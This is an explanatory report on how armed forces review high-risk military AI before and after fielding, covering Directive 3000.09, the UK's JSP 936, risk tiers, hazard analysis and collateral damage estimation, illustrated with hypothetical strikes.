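# Reviewing high-risk military AI before and after use: impact assessment, testing, certification and independent audit

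## What is being reviewed, and why military AI needs its own review

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human eyes or judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in drone footage, ranking possible targets, steering a weapon or drafting a plan of attack. Much of it is now in daily use. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 people were using one American product, the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a push to use AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran.

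Reviewing such a system means asking whom it might hurt or has already hurt, and whether anyone could have prevented it. Ex ante review is any assessment, test or approval that comes before a force fields the system or puts it to a new use. Ex post review is the monitoring, investigation and auditing that come afterwards. In both, reviewers look for civilian harm, which means death or injury of civilians and damage to what they depend on, whether or not the attack was lawful. They also look for unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects, including a force's own troops, that commanders did not mean to attack.

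It is unclear whether AI makes such damage rarer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI in defence and intelligence, says that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. A commander can learn little from either source about what a particular system will do in a particular town.

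### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. Autonomous drones operate in a region for a month and kill several civilians because the software misclassifies them when it sees the patterns on their traditional local clothing from a certain angle. The force had tested the drone against typical local dress, but never from that angle. Several platoons report similar deaths.

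Governments disagree about where this category begins. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the dispute at the 2025 talks in Geneva. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, and warned that dropping "identify" would include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others answered that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin think the wording matters to states because it determines which of their weapons a future agreement would affect.

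A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions, but a person still decides. Maven is the best-known American example, and its history shows why one approval may not stay valid. It began as a tool for analysing video, and operators who experimented with it began using it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) call this kind of drift "intention creep" in *Designing Lawful Military AI*. Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), so a flaw in it can now affect work that separate programs used to do.

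This kind of system can do harm even with human approval. Assaad and Dorsey point to Gospel and Lavender, two systems built to generate targets in large numbers, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. Press reports indicate that they contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because their output was inaccurate. Assaad and Dorsey nonetheless think both systems could have passed a formal legal review, since the trouble lay mainly in how the military used them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Kwik notes that lawyers still debate whether the duty to review new weapons covers decision-support software at all.

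General-purpose language models are the newest kind of military AI. They produce text in answer to text, and their makers usually sell them to civilians as well. Staff officers can use them to summarise intelligence, compare courses of action or discuss a target, and NSPM-11 calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". A language model used to advise on targets is also a decision-support system, but it is harder to test than most. An image classifier has a fixed task, so a tester can count hits and misses on labelled pictures, whereas a language model has no fixed task because it accepts any sentence an officer might type.

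Kwik's second invented case depends on that difference. Officers under pressure phrase their questions to a targeting chatbot urgently, and the urgent wording shifts its answers towards speed at the expense of accuracy. A month later, a non-governmental organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian, even though earlier tests had gone well. Kwik remarks that testers could have tried writing in a panic, but people who know they are in a simulation may not write as the real officers did.

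### One strike, from sensor to explosion

A hypothetical strike shows where errors can enter. A drone films a walled yard at the edge of a town. Recognition software compares the shapes in the image with patterns from its training and labels a long truck a rocket launcher, with a score of 91 per cent. The truck may be a rig for drilling wells. The score is on the model's own scale and need not mean that 91 of every 100 objects labelled this way are launchers.

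Real targets are rare, so even software with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags. Suppose the software scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It correctly flags 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 198. More than two thirds of its 288 flags are then wrong.

Planners call the next step target development. Software combines the picture with other records, such as phone signals near the yard, a satellite image and a list of known military sites, and proposes the truck as a target. Even if the software matches these records correctly, outdated data can make its conclusion wrong. If the satellite image is two years old, for example, the building next door may still appear as a warehouse when it is now a clinic.

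Staff then estimate how many civilians the explosion would kill. A program that counts people in the video misses everyone under a roof, and a table of how many people are at home at night will be wrong at noon. Assaad and Dorsey write that designers rarely build safeguards for this estimate into the system, and doubt that doing so is technically possible.

An officer has to validate each target and approve the strike. An officer who must clear 100 proposals in a ten-hour shift has six minutes for each, including the time to notice that the satellite image is old. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly school strike in Iran had already raised concerns about the Pentagon's plans for AI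 targeting (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*), whether or not AI played a part in the strike. An officer who looks at the same footage as the software, with the box already drawn round the truck, also has little basis for questioning the software's answer. A second check catches the most errors when it uses a source that the software did not use.

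The weapon is now in the air, where the enemy can interfere with it. A false position signal can pull it off course. The enemy could also have fooled the recognition software on Monday morning with a plywood launcher. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure. Its definition of "unintended engagement" is broader than the one above because it includes civilian damage beyond what the law, the commander's orders and the rules for using force allow.

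After the explosion, someone assesses the result, often from the air. If drone footage shows rubble and no bodies, the record may read "one launcher destroyed, no civilians hurt". If that entry is false, testers and developers may still use it later as proof that the system works.

### Lawful, unlawful and accidental deaths

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, apply to the strike. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a military target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do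 what is feasible to check that the target is what they think it is, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be a mistake. Assaad and Dorsey stress that these duties rest on states and commanders, who cannot hand them over to technology.

These rules judge a decision by what the commander knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. If the strike kills a woman in the house next door, her death alone does not decide whether the commander broke the rules.

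Her death may be lawful if the truck was a launcher firing on a city, staff expected one or two civilian deaths, no safer moment was in sight, and the commander reasonably judged the loss not to be excessive. It may be unlawful if the commander had an hour to check the footage but did not, or knew of the clinic and chose the largest bomb anyway. Or it may be an accident, if the truck was a drilling rig, the staff made every check they could, and the software failed in a way nobody had seen before. Kwik defines a genuine accident as a failure that happens despite all feasible precautions, or one that nobody could foresee despite due diligence.

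Armed forces have an obvious interest in using that last category, and Kwik cites critics who accuse them of applying it too readily to flaws in targeting practice. Kwik's own argument is that a failure becomes much harder to excuse when it is repeated. For example, the first platoon whose drone misreads a clothing pattern may have had no way of knowing that this could happen, but once it has reported the resulting death, the risk of a similar death elsewhere is knowable.

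Reviewers therefore have to look for all three. If a program's civilian estimates are always too low, every commander who relies on it in good faith may act lawfully while its error keeps killing people. A review limited to crimes would miss those deaths. If a commander instead ignored a correct warning on the screen, checking only for software faults would not reveal it.

### Why existing checks leave a gap

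Armed forces tested weapons long before AI, and they could in principle test AI systems with the same procedures. But Kwik argues that a battlefield offers an almost endless range of possible inputs, so testers will always miss some rare and dangerous combination. Assaad and Dorsey accept that testing needs changes for AI, but they reject the view that the old methods no longer fit. They object that developers and buyers sideline testing for speed. A force may need both more checking after fielding, to address Kwik's concern, and more discipline before it, to address Assaad and Dorsey's.

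The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to keep technical documentation, show that the system conforms to the Act (sometimes to an outside body) and monitor it after sale, but these requirements do not apply to a military targeting system. The third paragraph of *Article 2* excludes any AI system in so far as its use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a public or a private body. Lawmakers revisited Article 2 in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and left that exclusion unchanged.

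Recital 24, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, explains that the Act excludes military AI because national security remains the responsibility of member states and public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. The argument about international law is fair for the rules on killing, since the AI Act contains no test of proportionality, but it is weaker for engineering. The law of war requires a commander to verify a target, but leaves each state to work out how many test images, logs or incident reports that takes.

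When a product has both civilian and military uses, the Act covers only the civilian ones. A company that sells a language model for both must meet the Act's requirements, but an army's use of that model to rank targets is exempt. If a police force later takes over a military system, the Act applies to the police's use. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, expects difficulty in separating exempt uses from covered ones, because national security and public security are hard to tell apart.

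American guidance for civilian agencies has a similar gap. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and to stop using it where they cannot properly reduce the risk. The memorandum, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), these systems include computer systems that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. Targeting software is plainly one of them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also excludes national security systems from agencies' inventories of their AI uses.

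The Biden-era memoranda also contained the exclusion, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0 era requirements* (2025). EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* recounts that the Biden administration dealt with national security systems in a separate memorandum, whose accompanying framework prohibited certain uses. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum in June 2026 and ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. Its definition of "AI incident response" covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data but does not mention injury to civilians. That definition would be a poor fit for a system that works as its designers intended but kills the wrong people because its users rush.

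The remaining rules are mostly policies that defence ministries write for themselves, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and the legal review that Article 36 requires of states party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) trace such internal tools from the first idea for a system to its retirement, and warn that their strength varies from state to state. The division of labour below is therefore typical, but no country is bound to follow it exactly.

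| Step | When | Question it answers | Who usually carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Before fielding | Does this system need review, and how thorough a one? | Defence ministry policy staff and the office buying the system |
| Impact assessment | Before fielding | Who could be harmed, how, how often and how badly? | The buying office, with legal and civilian-harm advisers |
| Legal review | Before fielding | Would its use be unlawful in some or all circumstances? | Military or ministry lawyers |
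| Test and evaluation | Before fielding | How well and how safely does it perform? | The developer, then military testers |
| Red-teaming | Before fielding | How does it fail against an enemy, a careless user or bad luck? | A separate military or contractor team |
| Certification | Before fielding | Does this version meet the requirements for this use? | A named senior authority |
| Monitoring | After fielding | Does it still perform as it did in testing? | The units using it and the office that bought it |
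| Harm investigation | After fielding | Did civilians die, and did AI contribute? | Military investigators, often with evidence from outside groups |
| Independent audit | After fielding | Do the earlier findings survive an outsider's check? | People who neither built, bought nor use the system |

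## Deciding which systems need review, and how much

A defence ministry has far more software than its reviewers can examine closely, so someone must first decide how much review each system needs. A payroll program and a missile seeker may both use machine learning, but a fault in the seeker is much more likely to kill someone. Officials often work from a few pages of description when they decide which systems need an impact assessment, long testing and a senior official's approval, and which can go almost straight into use. Too much review delays a system, but too little is harder to notice because nobody then estimates how the system could harm civilians or records how often it is wrong. If a strike later kills civilians, investigators will have no earlier measurements to compare with what the software did that day.

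It helps to start with how a system will be used instead of with the product. The assessor writes down who will use the system, for what decision and where, then traces how a wrong output could injure someone. The output might fire a weapon, tell an officer where to fire, or do neither. The assessor also considers how many people one fault could reach and whether anyone would have time to catch it. The written answer, with a name and date on it, determines the depth of the review and gives others something to challenge. The official rules follow this procedure only in part. The American rules are based mainly on who picks the target, and the British rules on how bad and how likely the harm is.

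### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Its first version dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or non-lethal, from design to use. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes any autonomous system that is not a weapon system, which is probably the widest gap for AI. For example, it does not cover a drone that only films, even if officers use the video to choose bombing targets.

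Within that scope, the review a weapon needs depends mostly on who selects its targets. Autonomous weapons select their own. Under the directive, these include operator-supervised weapons, which a person can monitor and stop but which can engage targets without a person's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact.

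An officer who sends a weapon against a particular formation of six enemy tanks is using it semi-autonomously, because the formation is a specific target group. Sending the weapon to find any tank of a particular model in the valley is autonomous use, because a model is not a specific target group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have split up to take cover by the time the swarm arrives, the directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

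The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. The text is looser than a defence official's statement to NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop.

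### The flow chart and its exemptions

A flow chart in the directive shows when a weapon needs senior review. The question comes up before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operations. An exercise does not count as fielding, but sending a prototype to the front does. A yes to any of these questions puts the weapon on the ordinary purchasing route, without senior review:

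1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon because it is not substantially different, or does the military intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that engages materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) to defend bases or crewed platforms against a sudden or mass attack?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that engages materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
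4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer might?

If every answer is no, three officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

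The exemptions for defence make sense where an operator has only seconds to respond to a missile. Kathleen Hicks, who approved the 2023 directive as deputy defence secretary, has cited Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns as autonomous systems that the military has used for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. But a ship's gun could fire on a friendly helicopter if its software mistook the helicopter for an attacker. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, but not the three senior approvals.

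The first question on the chart depends on what the military intends, which can change faster than the hardware. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly wait for an operator's decision before engaging a target. A drone like that may count as semi-autonomous because of a software setting and a standing order. The Department of Defense forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, but an officer whose radio link keeps failing has a reason to change the setting.

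The service or agency that wants the weapon also decides whether to submit it for review. Pentagon purchasing guidance must require a written record of each exemption, and a working group of officials from policy, legal, testing and other offices can advise on doubtful cases, but only on request. A service that is in a hurry or mistaken about its own weapon may never ask.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". Modifying an anti-tank weapon to attack lorries clearly changes its targets. An update that improves its recognition of tanks in fog changes the algorithm, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it needs the same three signatures again.

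### Waivers and the public record

Any of the four officials who take part in senior reviews may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive a review in "cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause sets no time limit and does not require anyone to carry out the missed review later. The separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality still apply.

Congress has since added some scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Lawmakers can therefore ask why a weapon skipped review. An earlier act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and another gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive. None of these duties, as the Service describes them, requires the Pentagon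 to tell the public.

Very little is known about how often senior review happens. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it. In August 2023, a senior official told DefenseScoop that the process had started but that the details were classified. Other officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons.

The count of zero could mean that the military had built nothing that needed review, or that the services had classed every doubtful weapon as semi-autonomous or exempt. An outsider cannot tell which without seeing the exemption records. Just Security knows of no report that the United States currently authorises offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and infers from the directive that it does not, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so.

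### Two schemes that sort by risk

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers far more software, including image recognition, planning tools and other decision-support systems, and language models used in personnel work. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones and common office tools "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low".

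Each use of AI within that scope gets an overall risk rating, which combines the impact of a harm with its likelihood. The rating determines who must approve the use, so even a cheap project may have to go to the ministry's top investment committee or to ministers. Leaders of medium- or high-risk projects must inform a named officer. Where an AI component carries "major" risk or worse, the project team must record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level. AI with kinetic effects (physical force) merits special attention whatever its rating, as do novel and contentious uses.

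The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose a targeting aid could cause a strike on a clinic. The project team lists an officer's check as a safeguard and lowers the likelihood from "likely" to "rare", which allows someone less senior to approve the project. If the officer has six minutes for each target, the check may catch far fewer errors than the team assumed. The person deciding which systems need review should ask for evidence that a safeguard works before letting it lower the rating, or also record the risk without that safeguard.

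JSP 936 is stronger on responsibility. Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. When a system moves from development to operations, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board also sends a senior civil servant a yearly statement of assurance, with evidence that an auditor can check. Naming an officer makes it easier to find who was responsible, but the officers are not independent because they still work for the organisations that want the AI.

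Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, had found no formal risk framework designed for military AI. *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, which Shanahan published on the law blog Opinio Juris in 2024, proposes one with five tiers. It first separates weapons from decision-support systems. The top tier is for weapons so dangerous that most states think nobody should use them, such as AI that replaces human judgement in launching a nuclear weapon. The second and third tiers are for permitted weapons of high and medium risk. The fourth is for "critical" decision-support systems with a direct link to fighting, such as a model that plans attacks, and the fifth is for non-critical ones, such as finance software.

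One scheme sorts weapons into risk tiers by lethality, autonomy, offensive or defensive purpose, whether the effects are reversible, and other factors. A lethal weapon that operates entirely on its own might be high risk, while a purely defensive one would normally be medium risk. These factors provide a fuller basis for classification than autonomy alone, but the scheme has no formula for combining them.

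Shanahan also suggests that forces might tolerate more risk in critical decision-support systems than in kinetic weapons. That is doubtful for a tool used to select targets for many strikes. A munition that picks the wrong object 5 per cent of the time will make about one wrong hit in 20 missions. If only 2 per cent of a ranking tool's approved proposals are wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 of them will hit about 20 wrong targets.

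### "High-impact" AI and what replaced it

For a while, the United States had a risk category that could include software other than weapons, because it was based on how AI was used. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The accompanying framework singled out "high-impact" uses of AI for extra safeguards.

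The category lapsed in June 2026, when the White House rescinded the memorandum and its guidance through NSPM-11. The replacement policy and an update to Directive 3000.09 were both due by early September, but neither seems to have been published as of early December 2026. The term may return, because the new policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and those rules have their own "high-impact" category.

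The 2026 defence act may provide another replacement. It orders a Pentagon team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, with standards for performance, testing and security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The framework could give targeting tools their own review, but that depends largely on which tools the team decides to cover.

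### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

CSIS wants the updated directive to cover software that commands weapons. It argues that the existing test depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. If a program combines sensor feeds, assigns a target and orders a drone to strike it, the program has selected and engaged the target, and the drone only carries out the order. One such program may eventually direct thousands of drones, and reviewing each model of drone would then miss the software that selects the targets. CSIS still urges the American military to start experimenting with autonomy now.

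It is less clear how much additional software this would cover. CSIS's proposed definition still covers only systems that act "without further intervention by a human operator", so it would exclude a ranking tool as long as an officer approves each target. But CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would probably include the ranking tool. The two formulations therefore conflict on a kind of software that armed forces already use every day.

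In July 2026, Just Security proposed a narrower update that would keep the present categories. It argued that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether the military chooses to let it act alone, so the same drone can belong to different categories under different orders. Loose terms can mislead commanders and voters and make it harder for states to agree on common rules. Just Security wants the Pentagon to say how tightly an operator must define a specific target group, and which category covers "agentic" AI systems, which plan and carry out several steps. It does not rule out covering software, because it accepts that autonomy may come to lie in the network that connects weapons.

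Shared definitions would not settle every case. Just Security cites reports that Russia's V2U drone can find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS thinks nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though it says the V2U has come closest. Whoever classifies the V2U would need technical evidence about it to decide which account is right.

Another argument for the narrower approach is that a few very senior officials cannot study every update to every planning tool, and their reviews of actual weapons might become shallow if they tried. This seems a good reason to have someone else review targeting software, though it doesn't justify leaving that software unreviewed.

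Congress has considered a middle course. A House committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. The analyst Bryan Clark called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Lawmakers were particularly worried about AI-generated target lists. The Senate committee's draft would put the standard of appropriate human judgement into law for military AI as well as autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the draft would also write the review process into law and create a central store of incident reports. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price,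 2026) reports that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

### Sorting three systems

Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes. Its software recognises tanks. In one mode, the operator taps a particular tank on a screen. In the other, the operator draws a box on a map and the munition attacks any tank of a certain model inside it. The second mode makes it an autonomous weapon, and since it is for attack, no defensive exemption applies. The munition therefore needs senior review before development and again before fielding if the army intends to use the second mode, but not if the army plans to use only the first, even though the software may be identical.

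The army also has a tool that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve. Under Directive 3000.09, the person sorting systems might decide that the tool is not a weapon system and is therefore out of scope, or might treat it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition includes software that points out targets to operators. Neither decision leads to senior review. JSP 936 plainly covers the tool, and in Shanahan's scheme it is a critical decision-support system.

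The last system is a language model that staff use for letters and meeting notes. Nobody reviews it as a military system, which is reasonable. Some months later, an intelligence officer with a backlog pastes in 40 reports and asks for a list of the most promising targets. The list looks tidy and goes to the targeting staff. The model, its licence and its entry in the software inventory have not changed, but a false sentence in its output can now contribute to someone's death.

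| System | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 | Five-tier scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that searches for its own tanks | Senior review, twice | In scope, with special attention | Probably high-risk weapon |
| Target-ranking tool with human approval | No senior review | In scope | Critical decision support |
| Language model for office letters | Out of scope | Out of scope while its output carries low risk | Non-critical decision support |
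| The same model drafting target lists | No senior review | In scope, if someone notices the change | Critical decision support |

The directive's rule on modified weapons does not cover the office model, because it compares a changed weapon with an approved one, and nobody approved the model as a weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy comes closer to covering it, because the exemption for office tools ends once the output is no longer low-risk. The policy also calls for a new ethical risk assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs alter the risk. But an exempt tool may have no project team to make that assessment, and repurposed AI need only meet the policy's requirements "in so far as is possible".

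A change of use has to trigger a review, even for a tool that has never had one. The simplest rule is that staff must ask for a review before they use any AI output in a decision about force. An officer with a backlog may not ask, so the military needs another way to detect the new use. It could require a review before anyone connects the model to a database of targets, since an administrator has to approve the connection, but this would miss an officer who pastes in reports by hand.

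Reading a sample of prompts would catch some of those cases. If one prompt in 100 concerns targets, a random sample of 200 has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one such prompt. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance drops to about 18 per cent, so a small cell that occasionally enters prompts about targets could go unnoticed for months.

The targeting staff can also check for an AI label when the list arrives. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one on documents and images made with AI. Staff could refuse any labelled list until someone has reviewed the tool for this use. The check fails if the officer retypes the list and leaves the label off.

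## Impact assessment: estimating harm to civilians before deployment

An impact assessment is a written forecast of the harm a system could do, with measures to prevent it. It is most useful while engineers can still change the design. Armed forces already have a detailed method for predicting how many bystanders a bomb will kill, but the method assumes that the target has been identified correctly, and recognition software can misidentify it.

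### Writing the assessment

Suppose an army wants software that searches drone video for truck-mounted rocket launchers around a town. The software sends each vehicle it flags to an officer, who approves or rejects a strike. The assessors begin by specifying the intended use and place, for example "flags launchers in daylight video, on farmland within 20 kilometres of the town, for an officer to check". This rules out use at night, on city streets or around any other town. "Supports targeting" would be too vague, because no result could contradict it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, build the same limit into a process for the Pentagon, in which confidence in a system applies only while it operates within its defined scope.

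Next, the assessors list who is exposed. They need more detail than a population total because some people face more danger than others. People who drive long trucks, such as well-drillers and crane operators, are more likely than other civilians to be mistaken for a launcher crew. The army's own troops could also be mistaken for one if they drive similar vehicles. Families near good firing positions are more exposed to a strike on a real launcher. The list needs times as well as places because people move around on market days and during harvests.

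The assessors then list the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm. It helps to separate a hazard from its result, because a drilling crew might die as a result of a recognition error, an old map or a rushed check, and each needs a different remedy. For each hazard, the assessors estimate likelihood and severity, give the source of every number and show a range where they are guessing. They choose measures to reduce the risk, estimate again with those measures in place, and record the remaining risk. A named official accepts or refuses that risk.

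Kapusta and colleagues want officials to weigh both a risk and any gaps in the understanding of it. They also warn that separate teams can each approve a dangerous system. For example, a safety board may find a robot's mechanics reliable without learning that a doctored image can make it move dangerously. Their framework requires a risk assessment but leaves the choice of method to the developer. This is flexible, but a company that could lose a sale can choose a method that makes its product look safe.

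### Finding hazards when nothing is broken

Targeting software can contribute to a death even when every part works, but many hazard analyses start with parts that might fail, such as a sensor or a data link. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a briefing from a US defence information centre, describes equipment risk and operational risk as merging, so that hazard analysis has to change.

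System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from unsafe decisions and commands. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each action, and what information comes back.
3. Work out how each command could be unsafe.
4. Find the reasons why someone, or some software, might give the unsafe command.

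In the launcher example, the loss is a civilian's death, and one condition leading to it is an approved strike on a vehicle that is not a lawful target. The drawing includes a commander who sets the rules, an officer who approves strikes, a crew and a weapon. Commands pass down this chain, and video, software labels and damage reports come back up. The analysts then check the commands for four kinds of error.

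| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it in the wrong circumstances | The officer approves a strike on a drilling rig |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Nobody calls off the strike when a bus stops beside the truck |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The officer approves the strike before staff check the list of protected sites |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The crew keeps attacking under a permission that covered only the morning |

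The last step is usually the most useful. Even when nothing has broken, an officer might approve the drilling rig because the screen showed the software's label first, because the officer read a score of 91 as a 91 per cent chance, or because 40 other proposals were waiting. Each reason suggests a design requirement, such as hiding the label until the officer has recorded a first impression, or showing the age of every image.

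STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the bus or the drilling rig deserves more attention. It also depends on an accurate diagram of how people use the system. Assessors who picture a careful officer with plenty of time will miss the queue of 40 proposals, and secrecy may keep them from watching the staff at work. Kwik's hypothetical chatbot, whose answers changed when officers wrote in a hurry, would be a hard test for STPA. An analyst might have caught the problem, but only by thinking to check how a question's wording could distort the answer.

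### Collateral damage estimation and no-strike lists

Collateral damage estimation predicts whom and what a strike will hit besides its target. The fullest public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A later edition is classified, according to Defense Daily, so outsiders cannot check what has changed. The 2015 method comes down to five questions:

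1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could another weapon or way of attacking reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. How many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

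The analysis has five levels, from a first look to a casualty estimate. Analysts use tables of weapon effects to draw a hazard area around the point of impact. If a protected building lies inside it, they try changing the weapon, the fuse, the direction of attack or the point of impact. A bomb that explodes in the air, for example, does less damage to buildings but puts people outdoors at greater risk. If analysts cannot keep the building out of the hazard area, they estimate casualties from tables of how many people occupy different kinds of places.

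Images used in an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver if intelligence shows no sign of change. This rule would exclude a two-year-old satellite picture, but it would allow a month-old picture of a warehouse that has since become a clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also caution that estimation is not an exact science and that the results are not ground truth, and they require staff to tell the commander about the assumptions and errors in each estimate.

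The commander considers the estimate but is not bound by it. Doctrine published in 2014 by CICDE, a French military doctrine centre, likewise treats the method as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction. Under American doctrine, a strike expected to cause more than a set number of civilian casualties used to count as sensitive and go through a special review, but the military removed this cut-off in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected in Defense Daily that, without something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

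A no-strike list records places that forces must not attack, with their coordinates and a code for their function. The United States puts hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams in its more sensitive category, and homes, markets and most power stations in the other. Staff compare each new target with the list. The Defense Intelligence Agency checks the entries for duplicates, mismatched names and wrong codes, since a hospital with the wrong code might not appear in a search for hospitals. A command may add an unverified site if the site is in danger, and may remove one that the enemy has begun to use for military purposes.

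Both tools mainly protect people and places near a correctly identified target. The first of the five questions concerns identification, but the 2015 edition reworded it to reflect that identification is "not primarily the responsibility" of the analyst making the estimate. The analyst therefore estimates the effects around the target, assuming that someone else has identified it correctly.

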